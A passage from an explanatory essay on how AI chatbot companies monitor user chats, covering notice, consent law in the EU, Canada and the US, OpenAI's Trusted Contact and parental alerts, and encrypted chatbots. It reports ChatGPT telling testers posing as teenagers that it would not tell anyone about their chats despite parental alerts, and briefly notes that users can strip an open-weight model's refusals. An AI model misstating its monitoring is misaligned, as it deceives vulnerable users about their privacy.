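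The third moment, when a chat goes to human review, is the worst time to notify a dangerous user. In the San Francisco case, an automatic notice would have told a man who said he had bought a rifle that the company was looking into him, possibly days before any officer was told. An innocent user could do little with the notice, because she can't take back the flagged message and deleting the chat may not delete the company's copy. The case for immediate notice is stronger when only the user is at risk, and with its Trusted Contact feature, OpenAI warns users that it may alert the person they have named.

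After a review, the company knows much more about whether a notice would be dangerous. If the reviewer found only a man venting about his boss, telling him about the review gives nothing away to an attacker. He may be unsettled to learn that a stranger has read his private conversation, and he may confide less in future, but discomfort at learning what happened is hardly a good reason to keep it from him. If the company has called the police, it may have to delay the notice until they have finished, and some laws forbid telling a suspect about a report at all. Similarly, American law normally requires that the target of a police wiretap be told within 90 days of the end of the tap, but a judge can postpone this for good cause.

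### Telling users that someone has read a chat

Users typically can't find out whether anyone has read a particular conversation, and the chat window looks the same either way. The companies say that people review some chats, but Christakis points out that they rarely specify when a given user's chat is reviewed.

Christakis recommends that companies tell users, in a standard notice in the interface, that people may review some chats and how long the company keeps the reviewed ones. Christakis also recommends that, where feasible, companies notify users when a conversation goes to human review, or at least give them a log of the kinds of access that have occurred and how these affect storage. Estonia has a similar system that lets patients look up who has opened their health records.

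"Where feasible" is a large qualification, because immediate notices could tip off a suspect and would help people find the limits of the system. Someone could send slightly different threats from several accounts and learn which wording brought in a reviewer. A log that the company updated monthly with only a broad category, such as "safety review", would make this much slower. A log is also less intrusive than a stream of alerts, though it won't inform users who never open it.

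Protecting users' privacy can also make it harder to notify them. Google and Anthropic say that they separate chats from users' identities before people review them, so a reviewer wouldn't know whom to notify. But the software could record the review in the user's account before removing the identifying details, without telling the reviewer anything. This seems a reasonable burden for a company, although the account would then hold a record that someone had found the user's chat worth checking. A person who shares a phone with a violent partner might not want that record to be visible.

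If a company withheld log entries during police investigations, an empty log couldn't prove that nobody had read anything, and the company should say so on the page. It would also have to decide whose access to include. Christakis cites a NordVPN analysis that identified at least six kinds of people or systems with potential access to ChatGPT conversations, including employees, contractors, automated classifiers and the company that runs the servers. Software scans everything, so an entry for every automated scan would make the log unreadable. Entries for access by people, with the date, purpose and outcome, would give users most of the information they'd want.

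Such a log doesn't let users consent to a review, because it records one that has already happened. But it would make the monitoring easier to check, both for users and for outsiders. If 10,000 volunteers shared their logs with a researcher and 20 had an entry for a safety review that led to no action, the researcher could make a rough first estimate of how often staff read the chats of people who had done nothing wrong.

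## How courts and regulators test consent

A well-timed notice may still not produce consent in law, because judges and regulators have their own tests for it. Suppose the woman who wants help with her cover letters sees two sentences above a "Continue" button:

> By continuing, you agree to our Terms and Privacy Policy. We may review chats to keep our services safe.

Suppose a user presses the button to accept an AI company's policy without opening the links. The policy explains that software scans every chat, that staff read the ones it flags, and that the company may contact the police to prevent serious harm. The user can't switch any of this off. Pressing the button would almost certainly not count as valid consent to monitoring in the European Union, and probably not in Canada. In the United States, it might cover some of the monitoring but not all of it.

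### The European Union

The GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. The company must be able to prove that the person consented, keep a written request for consent distinct from other matters, and make consent as easy to withdraw as to give.

Pressing "Continue" is an action, but it mainly shows that she wants an account. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar button in *Planet49* (2019), a case about an online lottery whose entry page had a pre-ticked box accepting cookies. The court held that leaving the box ticked wasn't active consent, and that pressing the button to enter the lottery didn't show agreement to the cookies. The woman's screen has the same fault. Its wording isn't specific, since "review" could mean a scan for threats or a contractor checking the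 quality of the answers. She is also poorly informed, because few people would guess from the screen that the company might call the police.

Even if the company fixed these faults with a clearer sentence and a separate, empty box, it would still have to show that consent was freely given. Article 7 of the GDPR requires courts and regulators to take "utmost account" of whether a company makes its service conditional on a use of data that the service doesn't need, and the preamble presumes that such consent isn't free. If a person would lose the whole service by refusing, her agreement shows that she wants the service, but not whether she accepts the extra use of her data. This test is stricter than the baseline test for coercion that Dougherty traces to Nozick, which her choice would pass.

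The Court of Justice applied the rule to Facebook in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). It held that users must be free to refuse particular uses of their data that the contract doesn't require and still keep the service. The company may, if necessary, charge an appropriate fee for an equivalent version without those uses. By this reasoning, a chatbot company that relied on consent for monitoring would have to offer an unmonitored version, and people planning attacks would have a strong reason to choose it.

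In the same case, the court held that a use of data is necessary for a contract only if it is objectively indispensable to the contract's main purpose. Monitoring seems to fail this test, even if the company argues that nobody can responsibly run a chatbot without it, because a chatbot can improve a cover letter whether or not anyone reads the conversation. If monitoring did pass, the contract itself would be a legal basis and the company wouldn't need consent. Consent that a company demands as a condition of service is therefore usually either invalid or unnecessary.

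Consent is also hard to rely on because users can withdraw it. A user who consented with one click must be able to withdraw with about as little effort, and the company must then stop any monitoring that rested on that consent. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, states in its 2020 guidelines that a company can't switch to another legal basis when its users' consent turns out to be defective. A company that intends to monitor everyone therefore does better to rely on another basis from the start, such as legitimate interest, than to ask for consent.

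### Canada

Under PIPEDA, Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, consent is valid only if it is reasonable to expect a company's users to understand the nature, purpose and consequences of what they are agreeing to. Even with valid consent, the company may use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances. Unlike the GDPR, PIPEDA accepts implied consent when the information isn't sensitive and people would reasonably expect the use.

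Four Canadian regulators applied these rules and their provincial counterparts to ChatGPT in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (6 May 2026). They examined how OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models that ran ChatGPT when the investigation began in 2023. Safety monitoring wasn't among the seven issues they investigated, so they made no finding on whether users had agreed to it, but their findings on training show how regulators assess a chatbot's sign-up notice.

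ChatGPT's notice to new users advised them not to share sensitive information and said, "Chats may be reviewed and used to train our models", with a link to a help page. OpenAI argued that people who then typed something had given implied consent. Canada's federal regulator and those of British Columbia and Alberta disagreed, concluding that OpenAI should have obtained express consent. In their tests, the notice appeared only once, and people without an account saw it only after ChatGPT had answered their first message. When ChatGPT was new, many users didn't understand what training involved or that human trainers might read their conversations, and not all of them would have read the policies. OpenAI had separated the chats from users' accounts and filtered out some identifiers, but the filter left in opinions and personal characteristics, which can reveal someone's ethnicity or health.

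OpenAI also told the regulators that by October 2023 only a negligible number of Canadian users had opted out of training. The regulators didn't accept this as a sign that users were content. People who haven't heard of a practice don't look for a way to stop it, and until April 2024 anyone who opted out through the account settings also lost their chat history. The regulators called this a deceptive design pattern.

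Quebec's regulator reached a different result under the province's own law. It had provisionally found the notice inadequate for everyone, but it reversed that finding for people with an account or the app after OpenAI showed that these users had also seen a separate window about reviews and training. It still held that the training setting should have been off by default.

| Regulator | Did the original notices secure consent to training on chats? | Where the matter stands |
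|---|---|---|
| Federal | No | OpenAI may now rely on implied consent if it keeps up its new safeguards |
| British Columbia and Alberta | No | No finding on whether the new safeguards are enough for chats |
| Quebec | Yes for people with an account or the app, no for people using the website without one | Unresolved, though OpenAI has promised to show the notice before the first message |

Philippe Dufresne, the federal privacy commissioner, said the conclusions differed because the laws differ (*Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation*, 2026).

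The regulators assessed purpose separately from consent. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), they accepted that the benefits of training on users' chats were proportionate to the risk, even though most of them found that OpenAI lacked valid consent for it. A company that monitors chats could be in the same position. Few people would object to preventing a shooting as a purpose, but an appropriate purpose doesn't establish consent. The regulators also looked at whether OpenAI had collected more than it needed, and a company that read months of someone's chats to check one joke might have trouble justifying how much it read.

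The federal regulator now accepts implied consent to training because people know more about AI than they did in 2022, and because OpenAI has a better tool for removing identifying details. Neither reason applies well to monitoring. Most of the chatbot users Malki and colleagues surveyed hadn't heard of staff reading chats, and a company can't report someone to the police after removing everything that identifies them. PIPEDA also requires that users understand the consequences, and the woman with the cover letters could hardly infer from "keep our services safe" that the police might visit her.

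British Columbia's law allows a company to treat silence as consent if it gives people a notice they can understand and a reasonable opportunity to decline, and if the use is reasonable given how sensitive the information is. These conditions resemble the ones Simmons set for the silent board members. The woman's screen doesn't meet them, since she can decline only by not using the chatbot.

### Wiretap law in the United States

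The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR or PIPEDA, so people who object to a company reading their messages often sue under wiretapping laws. The federal Wiretap Act forbids intercepting a communication but makes an exception if one party to it has consented. Some states, including California, Florida, Maryland and Pennsylvania, require the consent of all parties.

These laws don't fit chatbots well. When a user writes to a company's chatbot, the company is arguably the other party to the conversation, so it isn't eavesdropping by reading the messages. Plaintiffs therefore tend to focus on outsiders, such as advertisers or contractors. The laws also protect only the people in the conversation. If a man describes his wife's worries to a chatbot, she isn't a party to the chat, so the laws don't require her consent.

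The most important early case on privacy policies as consent was about Gmail. Users complained that Google scanned their email to build profiles of them and choose advertisements, and Google replied that they had agreed to its terms. Judge Lucy Koh examined those terms in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2013). One clause reserved a right to "pre-screen, review, flag, filter" content. Koh held that this was at most consent to screening out objectionable material, such as pornography, and not to scanning for profiles and advertising. Another clause stated that advertisements "may be targeted" to the content of stored information, which Koh found showed only that Google was able to intercept messages, not that it would.

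Google also argued that people without Gmail accounts had consented by emailing Gmail users, since everybody knows that software processes email. Koh rejected this argument too, because accepting it would leave little of the rule against interception.

Koh's reasoning is fairly favorable to safety scanning. A clause about screening for dangerous content might well count as consent to that screening, though not to training or advertising. The clause would be hard to read as consent to a police report, which affects a user much more than filtering her messages does. The word "may" is also a weakness in the woman's screen. A company could avoid the problem by writing "Software scans every chat, and our staff read some of them", which is also more informative.

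The Gmail users still couldn't sue as a group, because Koh refused to certify a class in March 2014. ArentFox Schiff's *That Well-Timed Ad Wasn't Coincidental, Grandma* reports that she refused because some users might have learned about the scanning in other ways and kept using Gmail, which could amount to implied consent. The court would have had to ask what each person knew. That is a sensible view of consent, but it makes lawsuits over small individual harms hard to bring. In a later case, *Matera v. Google*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Google changed its agreements after the 2013 ruling.

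### The reasonable user

*Calhoun v. Google* concerned people who used Google's Chrome browser without "sync", a feature that copies their browsing data to their Google account. Chrome's privacy notice said that the personal information Chrome stored wouldn't go to Google unless they turned sync on. The plaintiffs alleged that Google collected their cookie identifiers and browsing history anyway. Google pointed to its general privacy policy, which disclosed that it gathers data from sites that use its services. The trial judge held a seven-and-a-half-hour hearing, with expert witnesses, on whether Google collected the same data from other browsers. She found that it mostly did, and concluded that the general policy applied and the users had consented.

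An appeals court reversed the decision in *Calhoun v. Google, LLC* in August 2024. Smith (2024) explains in the opinion that the trial judge should have asked what a reasonable user would have understood from all of the disclosures together. That user is an ordinary member of the public, without "the skill of an experienced business lawyer". The company has to prove that users consented to the particular conduct or to something substantially the same. Disclosures aren't enough if a user could plausibly have read them as not revealing the practice.

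The court held only that the question of consent needed a trial, not that the users had refused consent. In June 2026, apparently in the same litigation, a federal judge let Chrome users continue with wiretap and privacy claims because Google hadn't yet shown that they had consented, according to Mealey's *Chrome Users Allowed To Pursue Federal Wiretap Act, Privacy Claims Against Google* (2026). Law360's *Google Can't Ditch Most Chrome Privacy Claims* reports that the users were by then suing as individuals after failing to get a class certified.

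*Calhoun* matters for chatbots because chatbot companies also spread information over several pages, and a specific reassurance on one page can undermine a general disclosure on another. Google's description of its Keep activity setting and Anthropic's page on government requests could both falsely reassure readers in this way. Under *Calhoun*, a court would read the pages together and ask how an ordinary reader would understand them.

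### Wiretap suits over chatbots

Courts have begun to apply these rules to AI products, mostly in early rulings that decide only whether a case may go ahead. In August 2025, a federal court allowed a California claim to proceed against ConverseNow, whose AI took a customer's order when she phoned Domino's. According to Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025), the court found that ConverseNow could count as an outsider listening in, rather than an extension of Domino's, because it allegedly used callers' data to improve its own services. A federal judge ruled similarly in August 2026 in a case against Otter.ai, which makes software that transcribes meetings. Dinzeo (2026), in *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law*, sees that ruling as an early clue to how courts may treat the suits over ChatGPT and Grok.

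Claims under federal law alone may be weaker. In January 2026 an Illinois court dismissed a claim over AI transcription of calls to dental clinics, and Holland & Knight (2026) point out that the plaintiff hadn't sued under any state wiretap law.

The ConverseNow ruling suggests that when a chatbot company trains on chats, it matters whose chatbot the user is writing to. If a bank's assistant runs on another developer's model, and that developer keeps the conversations to improve its own products, the developer starts to look like a third party, because the bank's customer has accepted only the bank's terms. ChatGPT users are writing to OpenAI itself, so the third party would have to be someone else.

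Recent suits against OpenAI make similar arguments. *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which a ChatGPT user filed in May, accuses the company of disclosing users' confidential information without consent, in breach of federal and California wiretap law. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026), OpenAI responded to a privacy suit in August by arguing that the plaintiff had consented to its terms and privacy policy, which state that it may disclose prompts to third parties. The suit closest to the subject of human review came in September, when two more users alleged that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

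The legal weight of a sign-up click in these cases depends partly on the page's design. In August a California federal judge ruled that Grok's sign-up and chat screens don't give reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. The disputed clause governed where users can sue, but a company that can't enforce that clause will struggle to rely on consent to monitoring in the same document. Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that a month later another judge dismissed a suit over Meta's alleged collection of voiceprints because the plaintiff had agreed to Meta's use of his data when he opened his account.

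### The Sears case

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the American ban on deceptive business practices, has gone further than the courts by objecting to an accurate disclosure because of where it appeared. In 2009 it brought a case against the retailer Sears, which had paid customers $10 to join an online "community" and install research software. Sears told them the software would track their "online browsing", but it recorded nearly everything they did on the internet, including the contents of shopping carts, online bank statements and drug prescription records. Sears described this in full in a long license agreement near the end of registration, starting at about the 75th line.

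The FTC charged Sears with deceiving its customers, even though the agreement they had accepted was accurate. Sears settled, so no court tested the FTC's theory. The settlement required Sears to destroy the data it had collected. For any future tracking software, Sears also had to disclose clearly and prominently what the software would record, before installation and separately from any license agreement.

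The woman's screen resembles the one Sears used. "We may review chats to keep our services safe" is true, as "online browsing" was, but it understates a practice that can lead to a deputy visiting someone's home. If the FTC took the same view of chatbots, the fuller account in the privacy policy wouldn't protect the company. A company could reply that Sears recorded far more than its customers would have guessed, while most chatbot users face nothing worse than an automated scan. That distinction is fair for scanning, but less so for referrals.

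### Heppner's chats with Claude

In *United States v. Heppner*, a privacy policy worked against a user in a different way. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, was charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was a target of the investigation, he used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defense, without his lawyers suggesting it. When the FBI searched his home, it seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges, and his lawyers argued that attorney-client privilege protected them.

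Judge Jed Rakoff rejected Heppner's claim of privilege in February 2026. Privilege applies only to confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. In *Memorandum*, Rakoff (2026) held that Claude isn't a lawyer and that this "alone disposes" of the claim. Among his further reasons, he found that Heppner could have had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality, because he had shared his thoughts with an outside company and because of Anthropic's privacy policy. Rakoff described the policy as one "to which users of Claude consent", and noted that it let Anthropic collect chats, train on them, and disclose them to third parties including government regulators.

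Rakoff didn't discuss whether Heppner had read the policy. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Loose AI Prompts Sink Ships*, the company's right to disclose chats in legal disputes would probably surprise most people. The law firm Cahill notes in *SDNY Judge Finds Criminal Defendant's Case Strategy Communications with Gen AI Tool* that the court also didn't consider whether opting out of training would have made the chats more confidential.

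Lawfare criticizes Rakoff for treating the policy as decisive. It contrasts this with cloud storage, where a law firm can keep privileged files on another company's servers without losing the privilege if the company takes reasonable steps to protect them. The comparison is good, but the criticism is overstated, since Heppner would have lost even without the policy. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that the ruling leaves open how another provider's policy might change the analysis, and that the ruling contrasts with a Michigan court's decision on a litigant's use of ChatGPT.

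Nobody asked the court in *Heppner* whether Anthropic's staff were entitled to read Heppner's chats, so the decision is not a ruling on monitoring. The government got the documents from his home under a search warrant, not from Anthropic.

### Whether unread terms should count against a user

In the Gmail case and *Calhoun*, a company offered its policy as proof that users had given permission, and the courts interpreted any ambiguity against the company. In *Heppner*, the government used a policy to show that chats weren't confidential, and the policy counted against a user who may never have opened it. The cases differ because courts construe privilege narrowly, since it keeps relevant evidence out of a trial, and require the person claiming it to prove it. As a result, a policy a user hasn't read can give her some protection against the company but also count against her in court.

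Even under *Calhoun*, not reading the disclosures is no excuse. The court asks whether a reasonable user who had looked at all of them would have understood them, and if so, the real user is generally bound. This is defensible, because a company can't check what each of a billion people has understood. If ignorance were always an excuse, users who read the policy would also have weaker claims than those who didn't, which seems unfair and would discourage reading. But companies know that hardly anyone reads their terms, and a strict rule would let them give themselves any permission they liked, as long as they wrote clearly.

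English judges faced the problem of unread terms on tickets and receipts long before websites existed. In *J Spurling Ltd v Bradshaw* (1956), Lord Denning wrote that some clauses would need to be in red ink, with a red hand pointing to them, to give sufficient notice. The more unreasonable a clause is, the more a company has to do to bring it to the customer's attention. For chatbots, this would mean that unread terms could cover unsurprising practices, such as automated scanning for malware. The company would have to disclose human review on the sign-up screen and make the possibility of a police report hard to miss, and a user who ignored that warning would then have little ground for complaint.

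A prominent warning shouldn't automatically end all of a user's confidentiality. A therapist who explains that he may have to act if someone is in danger hasn't made everything else his client tells him available to a prosecutor. Anthropic's policy allowed disclosure well beyond emergencies, so Rakoff had more to rely on than a warning of that kind. But if courts treat any reserved right to disclose as the end of confidentiality, a clause that a company wrote for a few dangerous users will weaken the legal position of all the others.

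## Asking users to opt in to monitoring

A sign-up button combines several requests, which makes it hard for a court to tell what a user has agreed to. A company could instead ask about monitoring separately and let users who decline keep using the chatbot. OpenAI does something similar for one kind of alert. Its Trusted Contact feature, which it began rolling out on 7 May 2026, lets an adult user choose someone for the company to notify if the user seems to be at serious risk of suicide.

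### From invitation to alert

Suppose a woman who has had depression sets up ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature while she is well and names her brother as the contact. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and its help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describe the steps that follow.

She enters her brother's email address in her settings. ChatGPT sends him an invitation that explains the role, and he has a week to accept. If he declines, she can pick someone else, but OpenAI doesn't let her invite him again.

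Months later she writes something that the software flags as a possible sign of suicidal intent. ChatGPT tells her that it may notify her brother, encourages her to contact him herself and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the chat, usually within an hour if OpenAI meets its goal. If they think the danger may be serious, OpenAI tells her brother in a short message that she discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern, and advises him on checking in with her. He doesn't see any of the chat. She can remove him as her contact at any time, and he can remove himself.

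The woman therefore learns about a possible alert before anyone reads her chat, which is rare in safety monitoring. OpenAI promises that no one will review the conversation unless she gets this warning. The promise presumably covers only reviews for Trusted Contact, since OpenAI also has people read chats flagged for violence and doesn't promise to warn those users first.

### What the user has agreed to

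Trusted Contact meets the usual conditions of valid consent far better than a sign-up click. Users who turn it on know what they are permitting, because they had to look for the feature and choose a person. They would lose only the feature by refusing, and they can change their minds.

Users can decide while they are well what should happen if they become unwell. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, held focus groups with people who had struggled with suicidal thoughts or survived an attempt. According to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), participants wanted a way to name a contact in advance, "while they were thinking clearly".

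The right to withdraw weakens this protection, since she could remove her brother on the worst night, perhaps just after the warning appears. OpenAI could delay each removal by a day, which would give her earlier decision more weight. But a delay would be dangerous for someone whose contact is a partner who has become violent, so letting people withdraw at once seems better.

Her brother presses a button to accept, but where the law requires a legal basis for using his details, OpenAI relies on its legitimate interests rather than his consent. It could hardly rely on his consent at the start, because his sister gives OpenAI his name and email address before he has agreed to anything.

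The woman can choose whether to have the alert and the human review that leads to it, and she has a say in whom the company contacts, but the scanning is not optional. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that when the chatbot detects suicidal thoughts and significant distress, it "may" suggest setting up a trusted contact. To do this, it must assess what people write before they have enrolled, even if it does so only while composing a reply. OpenAI's general monitoring also covers everyone.

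### Finding the feature

OpenAI told NPR it had seen "good adoption" of Trusted Contact but gave no numbers. The reporter, who uses ChatGPT, had never seen a message about the feature, and neither had her editor or several other users they asked. A colleague who opened a new account saw nothing about it either. When she asked the chatbot about the feature by voice, it suggested she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI said the feature doesn't yet work in voice conversations.

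A few journalists are too small a sample to generalize from, but a feature that people have to find in their settings will probably miss many who would want it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that ideally it would be offered to all users before an emergency. That would also be better for consent, because it is hard to weigh up a new arrangement during a crisis.

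Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubts that people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts will respond to a chatbot's suggestion. People who are seriously considering suicide tend to believe they are a burden on others. A trained clinician can also help a patient choose a trusted contact, which a settings page can't do. Allison (2026), in *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT feature can alert a trusted contact*, raises the concern that the people most at risk will learn to avoid whatever sets off the software.

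### Alerts to parents

ChatGPT's parental controls, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, can send parents safety alerts about their teenager. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, either the parent or the teenager can propose linking their accounts, and the other must accept. Safety alerts are then on by default. The teenager can't change the settings that the parent manages but can unlink the accounts at any time, and OpenAI tells the parent if this happens.

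The teenager formally agrees and can withdraw, but a 14-year-old whose parents pay for the phone may not feel free to refuse or withdraw. Medical researchers who enroll children face a similar problem, and they usually ask the parents for permission and the child for "assent", a weaker form of agreement that gives the child a say without leaving the whole decision to them. Parental controls fit that model quite well. Telling the parent when a teenager unlinks their account puts pressure on the teenager, but otherwise a child in trouble could stop the alerts without anyone at home noticing.

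The alerts now cover more. Parents may hear about serious self-harm concerns and signs of disordered eating, and OpenAI's *Esittelyssä käytönvalvonta*, the Finnish version of the page announcing the controls, records that the company added alerts about bans for violent activity in July 2026. OpenAI is also introducing alerts for when ChatGPT ends a conversation or suspends an account over violence. Parental alerts therefore cover danger to other people, unlike Trusted Contact, which covers only danger to the user. None of the alerts include the conversation itself. A teenager who linked accounts in 2025 agreed to narrower alerts, and that agreement doesn't obviously extend to the new ones unless OpenAI asked again.

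Families may also get less monitoring than they agreed to. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts without triggering an alert. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered alerts. The institute belongs to the nonprofit Common Sense Media and takes some of its funding from AI companies. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) adds that psychiatrists had judged that 251 of the 450 prompts warranted referring the teenager to a crisis resource.

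A message can justify showing a helpline number without justifying alerting parents, so two alerts for 251 such prompts is not necessarily a failure. OpenAI replied that much of the testing took place before its family controls had fully launched, and that linking accounts can take several hours while it checks the parent's identity. The institute answered that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours. If the alerts do depend on an account's history, that may be reasonable because one message is weak evidence, but few parents would guess that the alerts work this way.

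According to Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, ChatGPT also told testers posing as teenagers that it wouldn't tell anyone about their conversations. A teenager who hears this has good reason to disregard what the invitation said about alerts.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many families use the controls. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) mentions "encouraging engagement", and the company told The Logic, a Canadian news site, that it couldn't provide the share of minors' accounts linked to a parent. As a rough comparison, fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on by the end of 2022, according to a Washington Post report that Social Media Today cites. Meta's *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen’s Algorithm and More* (2026) states that the number of supervised American teenagers has more than doubled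 in a year. If the share had still been 10% before that, doubling it would leave four in five unsupervised. Parents also have to know that their child uses the product, as lawyers for families suing OpenAI have pointed out.

### Why dangerous users wouldn't sign up

Low enrollment would be a much bigger problem if companies made monitoring for threats against others optional. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100 intend to hurt someone. If 40% of all users agree to monitoring but only 5% of those 100 do, the company could monitor 400,000 people and still not be monitoring 95 of the 100 who intend harm.

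| | Opted in | Did not opt in |
|---|---|---|
| All users | About 400,000 | About 600,000 |
| Users who intend harm | 5 | 95 |
| Proportion who intend harm | 1 in 80,000 | About 1 in 6,300 |

The company would monitor 400,000 people, including five of the 100 dangerous people it was looking for. A person who refused would be about 13 times as likely to be dangerous as one who agreed.

False alarms make this worse. If the software wrongly flags one harmless user in 1,000, reviewers would read the chats of about 400 innocent people to find at most five dangerous ones, or at least 80 for each. If the company monitored everyone, reviewers would read the chats of more innocent people, about 1,000, but only ten for each dangerous user they found.

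This result depends mostly on the 5% opt-in rate, which may be too low. Few people open an account with a crime in mind, and someone who opts in at 20 might become dangerous at 24 without thinking about the setting again. The men in San Francisco and South Korea typed their threats into the threatened company's own chatbot, which suggests they didn't much care who might read them. If half of the 100 had opted in, the company would cover 50 of them. But valid consent has to be revocable, so anyone who started seriously planning a crime could opt out first. The company could treat opting out as a warning sign, but then people would come under suspicion for refusing to be monitored.

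A company could monitor far more people by switching monitoring on for everyone and letting them turn it off, since most would presumably leave it on. But leaving it on would be poor evidence of consent, for the same reason the European court rejected the pre-ticked box on the lottery page. The 95 would also still have good reason to find the setting and turn it off.

Asking users to opt in works better when the danger is to the user than when it is to someone else. A user who names a trusted contact is the person the alert protects, so she has a reason to agree, and if she declines, she is the one who goes without. NPR estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million people discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT each week. If one in twenty of them had a trusted contact, more than 50,000 people would have someone who might check on them, and the rest would be no worse off than before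 the feature existed. When a user wants to hurt other people, those people have no say in whether the user opts in.

The contrast isn't perfect, because a suicide devastates other people too, and someone who refuses an alert because she thinks she is a burden may be expressing her illness more than a settled wish. Doctors sometimes treat patients without their consent in an emergency for reasons like these. A company would need a similar justification to alert a relative the user hadn't named, and it would know far less about the user than a doctor would.

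### What saying no would have to change

Asking users to opt in to monitoring means little unless refusing makes a difference. With a meaningful opt-in, a user who refused all monitoring could still use the chatbot, perhaps for a reasonable fee, and the company wouldn't scan her chats for danger, let staff read them or report her to anyone.

If a user did not opt in, the chatbot could still refuse harmful requests, such as for help planning a bombing, because the model does this while writing its answer. But the company could no longer look across that user's conversations to learn whether they had asked for the same thing in ten slightly different ways or come back under a new name after a ban, and it would have nothing to give the police.

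Letting users opt out of only some monitoring would reduce safety less than letting them opt out of all of it. Opting out of quality checks by contractors, for example, would hardly affect safety. Opting out of human review of flagged chats could hurt innocent users. Software alone would then determine whether to close an account, with no reviewer who might recognize that a flagged message was a joke.

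### Chatbots the operator can't read

Some services already let users refuse monitoring more completely, because the company running them can't read the chats. Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal, runs one called Confer. The Freedom of the Press Foundation explains that Confer encrypts conversations with a key that the user's device creates and stores.

The model still has to process the words in readable form, and phones can't run a large one. Confer therefore runs the model on its servers, inside a trusted execution environment. This is a walled-off part of the hardware that even the server's administrators can't access, according to TechRadar's *Signal’s founder is taking on ChatGPT*. Remote attestation lets outsiders check that the hardware is running the published code and not an altered version that leaks the chats.

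On 13 May 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat for its assistant in WhatsApp, bringing a similar design to a much larger audience. The Cross-Border Data Forum, a policy research group, calls this protection "architectural rather than contractual", meaning that Meta has given up the ability to read the chats rather than just promising not to.

The protection depends on the hardware being secure. Researchers have broken trusted execution environments (TEEs), often by physically tampering with a machine, which the company that owns the servers is well placed to do. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) are skeptical that TEEs make AI compatible with secure messaging. Even so, a company that had to attack its own servers to read a chat would face a much larger obstacle than one that could open it on a reviewer's screen.

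According to *Lumo*, Proton's web page for its chatbot, the Swiss company behind Proton Mail keeps no logs of chats and encrypts saved conversations so that only the user's device can decode them. The encryption protects the stored copy, but users appear to depend more on trusting Proton while the model is writing a reply.

The most private option is to download an open-weight model, which its developer has published for anyone to run, and use it on a home computer. No data then leaves the machine. The developer also has no account to close, and a determined user can remove the model's trained refusals.

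### Christakis's Sealed Mode

Christakis recommends a Sealed Mode that falls between ordinary chatbots and those whose conversations the company can't read. The company would limit human review to exceptional cases, and it wouldn't train on the conversation, show advertising or use what it learned there in other chats. It would also delete records on a strict schedule and use encryption to limit its own access, so that privacy didn't depend only on its promises. Christakis doesn't settle on a single technical design and accepts that the proposal needs testing.

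Incognito Chat resembles Sealed Mode more in its encryption than in its safety checks, though the Cross-Border Data Forum, where Christakis is director of research for Europe, presents it as the moment Sealed Mode became a real product. If Meta can't read a chat at all, nobody there can review it in an exceptional case, so the services give up different amounts of monitoring.

| Service | Software can look for danger | Staff can read a flagged chat | Company can contact someone |
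|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sealed Mode, as proposed | Yes, at least for imminent self-harm | In exceptional cases | Perhaps, after such a review |
| Confer and Incognito Chat | Only inside the protected hardware | No | Not on the basis of what a user wrote |
| A model on the user's own computer | Only if the user installs it | No | No |

Software inside the protected hardware could detect that a user was suicidal and show a helpline number without informing the company. It could also alert a contact the user had named in advance, if the user had asked for this and could check the code. This would work like Trusted Contact, except that no stranger would read the chat first and more of the alerts would be mistaken.

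### Whether staying becomes a choice

In February, none of the five chatbots Christakis compared let users rule out human review. By December, WhatsApp users could talk to an assistant whose maker can't read the chat. Companies that monitor chats can therefore argue more credibly that their users stay by choice.

The alternatives have drawbacks. Confer runs open-weight models, and its free version allows 20 messages a day and five active chats, according to TechCrunch's *Moxie Marlinspike has a privacy-conscious alternative to ChatGPT*. Unlimited use costs $35 a month. Twenty messages are plenty for someone who wants recipes, but not for someone who works with a chatbot all day. A person whose employer has picked the chatbot can't switch at all. But someone who stays with a chatbot because the alternatives are worse or more expensive has still chosen it voluntarily.

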